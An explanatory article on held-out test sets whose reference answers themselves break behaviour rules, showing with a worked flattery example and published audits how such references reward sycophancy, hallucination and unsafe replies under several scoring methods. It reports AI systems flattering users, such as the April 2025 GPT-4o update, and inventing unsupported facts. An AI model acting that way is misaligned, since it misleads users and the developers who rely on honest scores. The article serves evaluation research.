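# Test sets that contain rule-breaking outputs: how they distort benchmarks, and what correcting them does to comparison with earlier results

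## What is a test set that rewards the behaviour it should penalise?

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure their models with benchmarks. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a dataset, or a group of datasets, together with one or more metrics and a way to combine the results. Many benchmarks store an answer to each question, and a model earns points when its answer agrees with the stored one. Sometimes a stored answer breaks a rule the developer has set for the model, so the model earns points for breaking that rule and loses them for following it. The developer can correct the stored answers, but earlier and later scores then come from different tests.

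### Test sets, references, rules and runs

A held-out test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training and use only to score models. A model can do well on its own training examples by recalling them, so it takes fresh ones to show how the model handles a question it has not met. The same caution applies after training, when evaluators try out different prompts and settings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends that they do this on separate items and not look at the final set until they have finished. (This has an awkward side effect, since errors can survive for a long time in items that nobody reads. The same guidance does recommend inspecting items by hand when choosing a benchmark.)

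Each entry in the test set is a test item, and the answer stored as correct or preferred is its reference. In a multiple-choice quiz the reference is a letter, while in a test of a customer-service agent it may be a short description of what the agent should do. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for models that rate other models' replies, describes the usual format for preference tests as a prompt with two replies, the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The chosen reply, which people or an automated procedure may have picked, is the reference.

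Behaviour rules are written rules about what a model's outputs must and must not do. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document contains hard rules, which neither users nor outside software developers can override, and defaults, which they can. One default is a norm against sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong. Other companies have comparable documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) splits three companies' rules into separate statements that a tester can check one by one, with 46 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 23 for Google.

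Models do not always follow these rules. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted its feedback signals. A developer in that position would want a reliable flattery test before the next release.

A run is one evaluation of one model on one version of a benchmark. (NAAIMES uses "testing run" more broadly, for a whole set of evaluations.) If a model scores 85% on a flattery test, the developer cannot tell from that run alone whether the score is good, because it depends on how hard the items are. The developer learns more by comparing runs, which can show whether the new model flatters less than last year's and whether the latest change in training helped or hurt.

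In OpenAI's own test of rule-following, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave 596 prompts to several generations of OpenAI models and had an automated grader judge each response against the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and the later GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and recommend comparing models with one another. They add that some of the rise was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to those models, even though every model faced the same prompts and the same grader.

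A difference between two scores is much harder to interpret if the scoring differs between runs. NAAIMES allows evaluators some freedom in how they prompt different models, but none in how they score the outputs: criteria, rubrics and graders should stay the same. Its guidance mostly concerns tests of what models can do and excludes tests of what they tend to do, which would include a flattery test. The argument still applies to those tests, because a difference in scores is evidence about the models only if the measure did not change.

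### Leaked items, wrong labels and rule-breaking references

Leakage is the presence of test items in a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact duplicates from reworded items. To look for exact duplicates, Xu, Liu and colleagues cut test questions into 50-character strings and searched for them in 46 terabytes of internet text (*INFINI-GRAM MINI*, 2025). They report contamination of up to 40% in SQuAD, a widely used reading test, and most of the matches they found included the correct answer alongside the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models (models given only the first, general stage of training) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

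A leaked item may have a fair question and a correct reference answer, but a model trained on that item earns the point by recall, so its score overstates what it can do on new questions. On a flattery test, a model that has memorised which reply the answer key favours would look well-behaved even if it wasn't.

An ordinary wrong label is a mistake in an item's reference that has nothing to do with the behaviour rules. For example, an annotator might compare two replies, neither of which flatters the user, and prefer the one that gets a date wrong. Gevers and colleagues trace poor labels to disagreement between annotators, annotators' biases, and automatic labelling in tasks where the right answer is not straightforward. Wrong labels lower good models' scores and can hide real differences between models. If the errors are roughly random, no single habit lets a model match them all. If they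 lean one way, for example because annotators favour long replies, a model can gain points by writing at length, but the rules may well permit that.

A rule-breaking reference is a reference that itself violates the behaviour rules. It is, in a sense, a labelling error, but every such item rewards the same forbidden habit, so a model can gain on all of them by having the fault the test is meant to catch. Leakage and ordinary wrong labels don't have this effect.

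Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a close parallel in tests for customer-service agents. Each task comes with a description of the expected behaviour, and a separate policy document states what the agent may and may not do. The researchers had language models rate separately whether the expected behaviour suits the customer's request and whether it complies with the policy. The researchers then read airline tasks that had scored badly on policy compliance and found five recurring faults in the expected behaviour, one of which was that it included forbidden actions.

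Koren and colleagues give the example of an airline rule that lets a customer change passengers' details but not the number of passengers. A tester might well write a task in which the customer asks to remove someone from a booking. If the expected behaviour for that task is to remove the passenger, an agent that refuses, as the policy requires, fails the task, and an agent that breaks the policy passes. Checking the expected behaviour against the customer's request alone would not catch the fault, because the two match. Koren and colleagues drew their cases from low-scoring tasks in tests that language models had written, so the finding shows that such references occur but not how common they are.

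The contamination rate, written ε (epsilon), is the share of test items whose reference breaks the rules. The name can be confusing because most papers use "contamination" for leakage, and a test set can have either problem without the other.

### The flattery test

A developer might have an assistant whose behaviour rules forbid it to flatter users, and a held-out test set of 1,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

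"Flatter" needs a definition, because agreeing with someone is often the right thing to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the reply endorses a claim, a preference or the user's opinion of themselves when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, telling a user that their sum is correct breaks no rule if the sum is correct. But if a user shares a job application with two spelling mistakes in its first line and calls it the best she has ever written, a reply that congratulates her and tells her to send it is sycophantic. If the test set stores that reply as preferred over one that points out the mistakes, the reference is rule-breaking.

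In 80 of the 1,000 items, the preferred reply flatters and the rejected one does not, so ε = 80/1,000 = 0.08. The preferred reply does not flatter in the other 920 items, which form the clean subset.

The 8% is invented to make the sums easy, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined human judgements that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest lean towards agreement in three such datasets, often where agreement was appropriate, so 8% should not be taken as an estimate for real test sets.

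The developer scores models on this test by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which a model ranks the preferred reply above the other. To rank two replies, the model assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to each reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and the higher number wins. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a formal version. For a test set $S$ with preferred replies $y^+$ and rejected replies $y^-$,

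$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words: one point for ranking the pair as the test set does, half a point for a tie, and then the average over all pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1.

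This formula does not include the behaviour rules. $y^+$ is whichever reply the test set stores in that position. An assistant that always ranks an honest reply above a flattering one therefore scores zero on the 80 items and cannot score above 0.92 overall.

### The dilemma

Suppose last year's model scored 0.85 on this test, and the team has only now discovered the 80 items, with a new model ready to evaluate.

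The team could leave the test alone, and the new score would then be comparable with the 0.85 in the narrow sense that both models were tested on the same items with the same answer key. But the score partly rewards flattery. If the new model has learned to flatter less, it loses points on the 80 items for that improvement and may score lower than its predecessor. A team that chooses releases by this score is partly selecting for behaviour its own rules forbid.

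Or the team could correct the test, for instance by swapping the labels in the 80 items so that the honest reply becomes the preferred one. Say the new model then scores 0.88. It is tempting to report an improvement of three points, but last year's 0.85 belongs to a different test. Write $w$ for the number of the 80 items that last year's model "won" under the old labels (leaving ties aside). After the swap it would lose those $w$ and win the other $80 - w$, so on the corrected test its score would have been

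$$\frac{850 - w + (80 - w)}{1000} = 0.93 - 0.002\,w .$$

Since $w$ can be anything from 0 to 80, that score could lie anywhere between 0.77 and 0.93. The new model's 0.88 might therefore be a large improvement or a step back. Scoring the new model on only the 920 clean items does not solve the problem, because last year's 0.85 was calculated on all 1,000.

An uncertainty of eight points in either direction is large compared with the differences that developers look at. In Guo and Wolfe's results, for example, GPT-5 Instant complied on 82% of prompts and its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 84%. Any careful team should number the versions of its test set, as NAAIMES recommends, but this doesn't help much with the comparison. Under the numbering NAAIMES suggests, the first digit marks a significant change of design and the last a bug fix. Correcting 80 wrong labels would probably count as a bug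 fix, so readers could tell from the version number that something had changed, but not how far the scores had moved.

The team still needs $w$, which it cannot work out from the headline score of 0.85 alone. The team can recover $w$ if it kept last year's item-by-item results or can still run the old model.

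## How does a rule-breaking reference earn points for a rule-breaking model?

Last year's model earned a point for preferring flattery on each of the $w$ items it won among the 80. Besides pairwise accuracy, developers also score models by the probability they give to the stored reply, by the words their output shares with it, or by asking another model to compare the output with the stored reply. In their usual forms, these are all reference-based metrics: the score rises as the model's output or choice agrees with the reference. A flattering reference can therefore reward flattery under any of them, but the size of the reward and the kind of flattering model that benefits vary a lot.

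### Log loss

To measure log loss, an evaluator gives the model the prompt and the stored reply and records the probability the model assigns to that reply. The model doesn't need to write anything. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A reference with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

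Suppose a model flatters with probability $q$ on every prompt. The probability it gives to one particular flattering reply is then $q$ times the probability of those exact words, given that it flatters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss splits into a part for the choice to flatter and a part for the wording. When the reference flatters, which happens in a share ε of the items, the choice costs $-\ln q$. In the rest it costs $-\ln(1-q)$. On average, the part of the loss due to rule-breaking is

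$$L(q) = -\big[\varepsilon \ln q + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-q)\big].$$

To find the best value of $q$, set the derivative to zero:

$$L'(q) = -\frac{\varepsilon}{q} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon(1-q) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \varepsilon.$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum. The model that flatters exactly as often as the test set does therefore gets the best score, and never flattering is optimal only if ε = 0.

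For the test with 80 flattering references in 1,000, the losses (in nats per reply) come out as follows.

| How often the model flatters | Loss on each of the 80 flattering references | Loss on each of the other 920 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.554 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.378 |
| 8% | 2.53 | 0.083 | 0.279 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.288 | 0.376 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

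The model that flatters on 1% of prompts scores about 0.099 nats per reply worse than the one that flatters on 8%. It even scores slightly worse than a model that flatters on a quarter of all prompts. This happens because the logarithm is steep near zero. The 1% model is ahead of the 8% model by only 0.073 nats on each clean item, but behind by 2.08 on each of the 80 items with flattering references. Even a single flattering reference would give an infinite loss to a model that never flattered.

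The formula assumes the same $q$ on every prompt, but in real models $q$ varies with the prompt. If the annotators preferred flattery mainly when users shared their own writing, a model that flatters only those users can score above the 0.279 in the table.

A developer might never notice the effect. Developers often report log loss per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and averaged over a 200-token reply, the 0.099 nats come to only about 0.0005 per token. A modest difference in how well two models predict ordinary wording would hide that completely. Rule-breaking references consistently bias log loss toward the rule-breaking model, but they seldom decide a comparison unless the models are otherwise very close.

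Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, describe the same weakness for invented facts. They point out that a model can get a low log loss only by giving reasonable probability to all the references, including the invalid ones. Their data came from Gigaword, a collection of news articles for which the model has to write headlines. In one example, the text announces a new Microsoft operating system, and the reference headline adds that businesses can get it on "Thursday", a day the text does not mention. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability here will also make up days for other headlines.

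Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 of these headlines by hand and found that 35% required new facts. If inventing a fact were a yes-or-no choice, as in the formula above, the best-scoring model would invent facts in about 35% of its headlines. The average log loss was 34.3 on the headlines with new facts and 20.5 on the others, so about a third of the references accounted for nearly half of the total loss. A developer could therefore reduce the total considerably by making the model better at inventing facts.

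They were mainly concerned with training, where models learn by minimising log loss, but evaluators compute the same quantity on held-out items. They dropped the examples with the highest loss during training. In the headline-generation experiments, they dropped 60% and then kept only high-probability outputs. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The resulting headlines averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for the best standard method and 3.63 for the human-written references. A log-loss test on the unfiltered headlines would probably penalise this more accurate model, because it has learned to give little probability to a third of the reference headlines.

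The paper's preferred alternative to log loss is distinguishability, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's outputs from the references. No single example can dominate this measure. In the flattery test, if the wording is otherwise alike, it reduces to the distance $|q-\varepsilon|$, so a model that never flatters receives a penalty of 0.08 instead of an infinite one. However, the best score is still at $q = \varepsilon$, so a model that flatters as often as the references do still beats one that never flatters.

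### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy has no such steep penalty, since an item is worth at most one point however confident the model is. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the clean subset and $v$ the share of the remaining items on which it sides with the rule-breaking reply. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, v.$$

The second term rewards the violation directly. Take a model A with $a = 0.90$ and $v = 0.05$, and a model B with $a = 0.88$ and $v = 0.60$. A is better on the clean items and hardly ever prefers flattery. With ε = 0.08,

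$$\text{A: } 0.92 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.832, \qquad \text{B: } 0.92 \times 0.88 + 0.08 \times 0.60 = 0.858.$$

B beats A by 2.6 percentage points overall. With each item worth up to one point, B scores about 18 points lower than A on the 920 clean items and 44 points higher on the other 80.

B draws level when its gain on the rule-breaking references equals its deficit on the clean subset, that is, when $\varepsilon\,(v_B - v_A) = (1-\varepsilon)(a_A - a_B)$. Solving for ε gives the contamination rate at which the order flips:

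$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{a_A - a_B}{(a_A - a_B) + (v_B - v_A)} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.55} \approx 0.035.$$

So 36 bad references in 1,000 are enough to put the wrong model on top. The threshold depends on the size of A's lead on the clean subset and on how much the models differ in how often they side with flattery. If A led by only half a point on the clean subset, 0.9% would be enough. If the models were only 5 points apart in how often they sided with flattery, it would take nearly 29% to overturn a two-point lead. Contamination therefore does the most damage when two models are similar in general quality but differ in exactly the behaviour that the rules forbid, which is the comparison a developer makes after training a model to stop flattering.

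Random wrong labels cannot reverse the order in this way. A model matches them about as often as it makes mistakes elsewhere, so $v = 1 - a$. The score becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$, which still rises with $a$ as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 8% random errors, A would score 83.6% and B 81.9%, so the gap narrows a little but the better model stays ahead.

B's preference for flattery also loses it points on clean items where the flattering reply is the rejected one, which limits the whole effect. If A and B are equally good on everything else and each prefers flattery at its own constant rate wherever it is available, B's two-point deficit means that a flattering reply is the rejected option in about 3.6% of the clean items (0.02/0.55), or roughly 33 of the 920. B still gains overall because the flattering reply is marked correct in 80 items, more than twice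 as many.

If all 920 clean items in a test set an honest reply against a flattering one, a model that always flattered would score badly even with the points from the 80 bad references. Those references would help only a model that flattered mainly on the kinds of prompt where the annotators preferred flattery. General preference tests are more exposed than tests built around flattery, because few of their items involve it. For any test, the useful comparison is between the number of items that reward the forbidden behaviour and the number that penalise it, which ε alone does not give.

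Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the preference labels used to train reward models (models that rate replies). Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a change the paper considers "unlikely to trigger any quality audit". Yet 11% of preferences flipped, so far more individual rankings changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. For one of the two models tested, accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% of labels corrupted. This is only an analogy, since the bad labels were in the training data and not the test set, but it suggests that a team shouldn't expect its overall accuracy to look odd when a tenth of its labels are bad.

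### Word-overlap scores

Some benchmarks have the model write a reply and then measure how much of its wording matches the reference. The two best-known scores are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. BLEU is based on the share of the reply's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, in its original form, mainly measures the share of the reference that appears in the reply.

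Suppose the reference for the misspelt job application is "This is a wonderful letter, so send it today." The table gives simplified versions of both scores for four possible replies.

| Reply | Reply's words found in the reference | Reply's word pairs found in the reference | Reference's words found in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix two spelling mistakes, then send it today. | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
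| A wonderful letter! Fix two spelling mistakes, then send it today. | 6 of 11 (55%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| What a wonderful letter! Send it today. | 6 of 7 (86%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| This is not a wonderful letter, so do not send it today. | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

The first two replies give the same advice, but the second puts the banned phrase in front, which raises the score in every column and doubles it in the last. The third reply also drops the advice, which raises the scores in the two BLEU-like columns further. The fourth reply contradicts the reference but still contains every word of it, so a reply earns points for flattering vocabulary even if it doesn't flatter.

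This crudeness makes overlap scores unreliable even when the references are fine. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares such metrics with human judgements of short factual answers and finds that the metrics consistently reward fluent but false answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used overlap scores and correct, human-written references to pick the more correct of two answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.26 for ROUGE and 0.02 for BLEU. Even the weakest model judge they tried reached 0.50 with the same references.

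*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) is about systems that turn a table of facts into a sentence. Many of the reference sentences used to score these systems contain facts that are not in the table. BLEU and similar metrics correlate poorly with human judgements on test sets with such references, so the paper introduces a metric that compares output with the table as well as the reference.

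*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough indication of how many points a system loses by behaving better than its references. The paper uses a dialogue dataset in which replies should rest on a supplied set of facts, but 54.8% of the dataset's replies mention people, films or other things that those facts do not support. Its tool finds unsupported names in a system's reply and replaces them with supported ones. For a chatbot based on GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), the share of replies that an automatic checker flagged as unsupported fell from 19.0% to 11.7%, and BLEU fell from 11.79 to 11.29. BLEU also fell for a second chatbot but rose slightly for a third.

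The checker is part of the repair tool, so some of that improvement was guaranteed. But human raters also saw an improvement. In a sample of 200 flagged replies from the GPT-2 chatbot, they judged 97.5% unsupported before the repair and 56.5% afterwards. BLEU barely changed, and for two of the three systems it fell. A fall is what one would expect if the references raise the score for unsupported names, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a reply that names one supported film will also fail to match a sound reference that names another.

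Kang and Hashimoto expected something similar for their headlines and warned that reference-based scores encourage models to imitate invalid examples along with valid ones. Their method still scored slightly higher on a version of ROUGE, at 23.2 against 22.8 for two standard methods. Overall, the evidence suggests that overlap scores more often fail to penalise rule-breaking than strongly reward it. A model gains much only if its rule-breaking involves set phrases, as flattery often does.

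### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades other models' replies. For questions with a right answer, the evaluator usually gives the judge the question, the reference and the reply, with instructions to mark the reply correct if it agrees with the reference. If the reference tells the applicant to send her misspelt letter, a judge that follows these instructions will pass a reply that says the same and fail one that points out the mistakes. Unlike BLEU, the judge will recognise the flattery however it is worded, so the reward for flattery is larger and more consistent.

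In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference even when it is wrong. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced the correct references with either random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, or plausible mistakes. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, the true one and one that matched the wrong reference. A judge that followed the reference would reject the true answer and accept the other.

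GPT-5 accepted between 98.5% and 100% of the answers that matched the wrong reference, depending on the dataset and the type of replacement, and rejected between 92% and 99% of the true answers. A developer who used GPT-5 this way to grade the flattery test would probably give flattering models nearly all the points for the 80 items.

Older judges were less predictable. On science questions with random wrong references, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the reference, but it also rejected about 86% of the true answers. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, came closer to overriding the wrong references, accepting 77% of the true answers and 47% of the matching ones. The same bad reference can therefore reward a violation, reward nothing or partly reward the right behaviour, depending on the judge. If a team switched its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between two runs, its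 rule-breaking references could count for more even if the test set stayed the same.

Flattering references probably belong with the plausible mistakes, since somebody preferred them to the alternative. When a reference contained a plausible mistake, GPT-4o accepted between 60% and 80% of the answers that matched it. Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed wrong references about as well as correct ones when the wrong answer matched the judge's own. If the same holds for flattery, a judge that favors flattery will readily follow a flattering reference. The experiments covered only factual questions, so this is a guess.

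They found that random wrong references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 points on a set of questions from web searches, but by only 22.5 points when it was told to base its verdict solely on the reference. "Accuracy" here means obeying the reference, which evaluators normally want. On a test set with rule-breaking references, the same instruction would lead the judge to reward more violations.

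Krumdick and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with human annotators about what was correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement (Cohen's kappa again) was 0.69 with correct human-written references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. An unrelated reference, from another question, gave 0.50. Agreement was therefore much lower with a subtly wrong reference than with an irrelevant one or none.

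In that experiment, judges given wrong references failed many correct answers but passed few incorrect ones, because an incorrect answer benefits only if it contains the same error as the reference. In one real case, a reference written by GPT-4 gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, which would not help a model that answered 2. But models that flatter a user all tend to make the same error as a flattering reference, so such a reference should lead judges both to fail honest replies and to pass flattering ones.

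Some benchmarks instead use the reference as an opponent. A judge compares the model's reply with the reference and picks the better one, and the model's score is its win rate. If the judge applies the behaviour rules, a flattering reference is very easy to beat.

Suppose models A and B each win half their comparisons on the clean subset, and flatter on 5% and 60% of the other 80 prompts. Suppose also that the judge always prefers an honest reply to a flattering one and calls it a tie, worth half a point, when both flatter. A then wins 97.5% of the points on the 80 items and B wins 70%, so their overall win rates are

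$$\text{A: } 0.92 \times 0.5 + 0.08 \times 0.975 = 0.538, \qquad \text{B: } 0.92 \times 0.5 + 0.08 \times 0.70 = 0.516.$$

The honest model is ahead, as it should be, but both scores are too high. Both models are exactly as good as the references on the clean items, yet both appear to beat them overall, even though B flatters on most of the 80 prompts. A developer who took 50% as the standard for release would pass B because of its easy wins over flattering references. All this depends on a judge that enforces the rules. A judge that favors flattery as much as the annotators did would pick the flattering reference over an honest reply. The experiments by Lee and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues used the reference as an answer key throughout, so they do not show which of these happens with real judges.

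### Scores that use no reference

A reference-free metric scores the output against the rules or the source instead of a stored answer. The simplest is a violation rate, the share of a model's answers that break the behaviour rules, as judged by a person or a model. Models that flatter on 1% and 8% of prompts get rates of 1% and 8%, whatever the annotators preferred, because ε does not enter the calculation. Guo and Wolfe's compliance figures for OpenAI's models are of this type.

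The checker still has to recognise a violation without a reference. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o mark single answers to questions it could not answer itself. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with a correct human-written one. Undeserved praise poses much the same problem, because a checker that overlooks the spelling mistakes in the job application has no basis for marking down a model that calls it wonderful. A checker can also pass forbidden behaviour for reasons unrelated to references. And a violation rate measures only violations. A model that answered every request for feedback with "I can't comment on that" would have a perfect score on flattery and be useless to the applicant, so most teams will still want a test that compares replies with good ones.

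## How common are rule-breaking references, and how do they get into test sets?

Auditors who have checked real references against a rule report that from about 4% to more than 80% of them break it. The flattery test assumed 8%. The rate depends at least as much on the rule as on the quality of the data. Most of these audits also covered training examples or a whole dataset, so the rate in the test split is often a guess.

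### Chatbots that should keep to a source

Some of the most detailed audits concern chatbots that answer from a supplied text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a widely used dataset from 2019, one person (the seeker) wants to learn about a topic, and another (the wizard) replies using a passage from Wikipedia. The wizard's replies serve as references for chatbots. CMU-DoG and TopicalChat have a similar design. CMU-DoG uses articles about films, and TopicalChat adds news and Reddit posts.

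Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked the replies in all three datasets against a strict rule that a reply may contain only what the supplied text supports. A true statement that the text doesn't support counts as a hallucination, as does a personal opinion. Two linguists read 200 replies from each dataset and found that 62.0% were wholly or partly hallucinated in Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. Pure hallucinations made up only 19.7% of all replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, where most hallucinated replies also contained supported content, but 61.4% in CMU-DoG.

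Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the rate at 74.4%. Sampling error in the linguists' 200 replies is about seven points either way, so it probably doesn't explain the whole twelve-point gap. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another less than the linguists did (0.75 against 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the two groups may have applied the rule differently. Because both groups read only training replies, the audit gives no direct figure for the test references.

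A follow-up project, *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), did cover the test split. *FAITHDIAL* used Wizard of Wikipedia conversations that the seeker had started and for which the wizard had a source text. Annotators went through all 791 of the selected test conversations, all 764 from the validation split and 44% of those from the training split. They judged 71.4% of the wizards' replies hallucinated and 20.9% faithful to the text. These percentages pool the three splits, and test conversations make up only 14% of the total, so the rate for the test references alone could differ somewhat.

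In one conversation, the seeker wants to learn to surf but is afraid of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The supplied text is a one-sentence definition of surfing. The wizard replies that they love it, uses a phrase from the definition and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. In the next reply, the wizard mentions a hidden cove with great waves and says good surfing waves are mainly found in the Pacific, although the text says only "the ocean". The annotators rewrote the first reply so that the wizard is a bot that cannot surf. A model scored against the original reply would score higher if it claimed to surf, which it can't do.

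When Dziri and colleagues later tested their chatbots on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, they did not compare the output with the reference replies, because so many of those replies were hallucinated.

### Models that exceed their references

The earlier audit also covered models trained on the three datasets. The same linguists judged 200 replies from each model to prompts from the test split. DoHA is designed to make better use of the source text, and CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added labels that steer it towards impersonal, supported replies.

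| Wholly or partly hallucinated replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| References (training split) | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the fault in their data. The evidence is clear for GPT-2, which showed the fault more often than the references did, by 15 to 19 points on every dataset, and for DoHA on TopicalChat. With 200 replies on each side, the smaller differences could be chance. CTRL did much better than the references on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies there were supported by the text and didn't fit the conversation, compared with 8.5% of the references. Often this was because CTRL had copied large parts of the text.

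GPT-2 hallucinated 81% of the time on Wizard of Wikipedia, compared with 62% for the references, so imitation alone doesn't explain its results. The researchers suggest several other causes, including the randomness in how models pick words and habits learned from internet text, but they did not test these separately. The references still seem to matter a great deal. In the FaithDial project, human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the T5 model when it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2% when it was trained on the corrected ones.

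### Safety preferences

Developers use preference datasets both to train models to behave safely and to test whether they do. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked two popular ones while building a cleaner training set. They took 43,452 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each reply safe or unsafe under their own policy, which covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

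The model classified 82.2% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, against 6.6% in HH-RLHF. It also classified 87.2% of the *rejected* replies in HH-RLHF as safe. These figures cover all the pairs, and there is no separate rate for the test splits.

Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted". They also report how many pairs have a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, and the counts for the other three combinations follow by subtraction.

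| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the last row are inverted. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The preferred reply suggests putting the plate in the trunk, and the rejected one offers no help. But by their judge's labels, inverted pairs make up about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF. In nearly all the other pairs with an unsafe preferred reply, the rejected reply is unsafe too.

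How much this harms a benchmark depends on the scoring method. If an evaluator used the preferred replies from PKU-SafeRLHF as an answer key, or measured log loss on them, roughly four in five items would reward unsafe behaviour. Pairwise accuracy would be almost unaffected, because a model comparing two unsafe replies earns the point for ranking the less harmful one first, which is arguably right. The relevant rate for pairwise accuracy is 0.3%, even though ε is 82.2%.

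Most of HH-RLHF consists of ordinary requests for advice, on cooking for example, where both replies are safe and the annotator preferred the more helpful one. These pairs have no bearing on safety, so the 87.2% is less alarming than it sounds. The 1.8% of pairs in the last row do reward unsafe replies, and that may be an undercount. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The preferred reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one declines. A judge could easily rate the preferred reply safe because it contains nothing dangerous, but training on the pair still teaches a model that agreeing is better than refusing.

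All these labels come from one model, GPT-4o-mini, applying one policy. Kumar and colleagues found that its labels matched human ones on 93% of 200 replies that models had written to harmful prompts. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labelled a reply safe that people considered unsafe. If it made the same kind of mistake on the datasets, the true contamination rates are a little higher than reported. The choice of judge also matters, since three other models agreed with the human labels on 82% to 91% of the replies.

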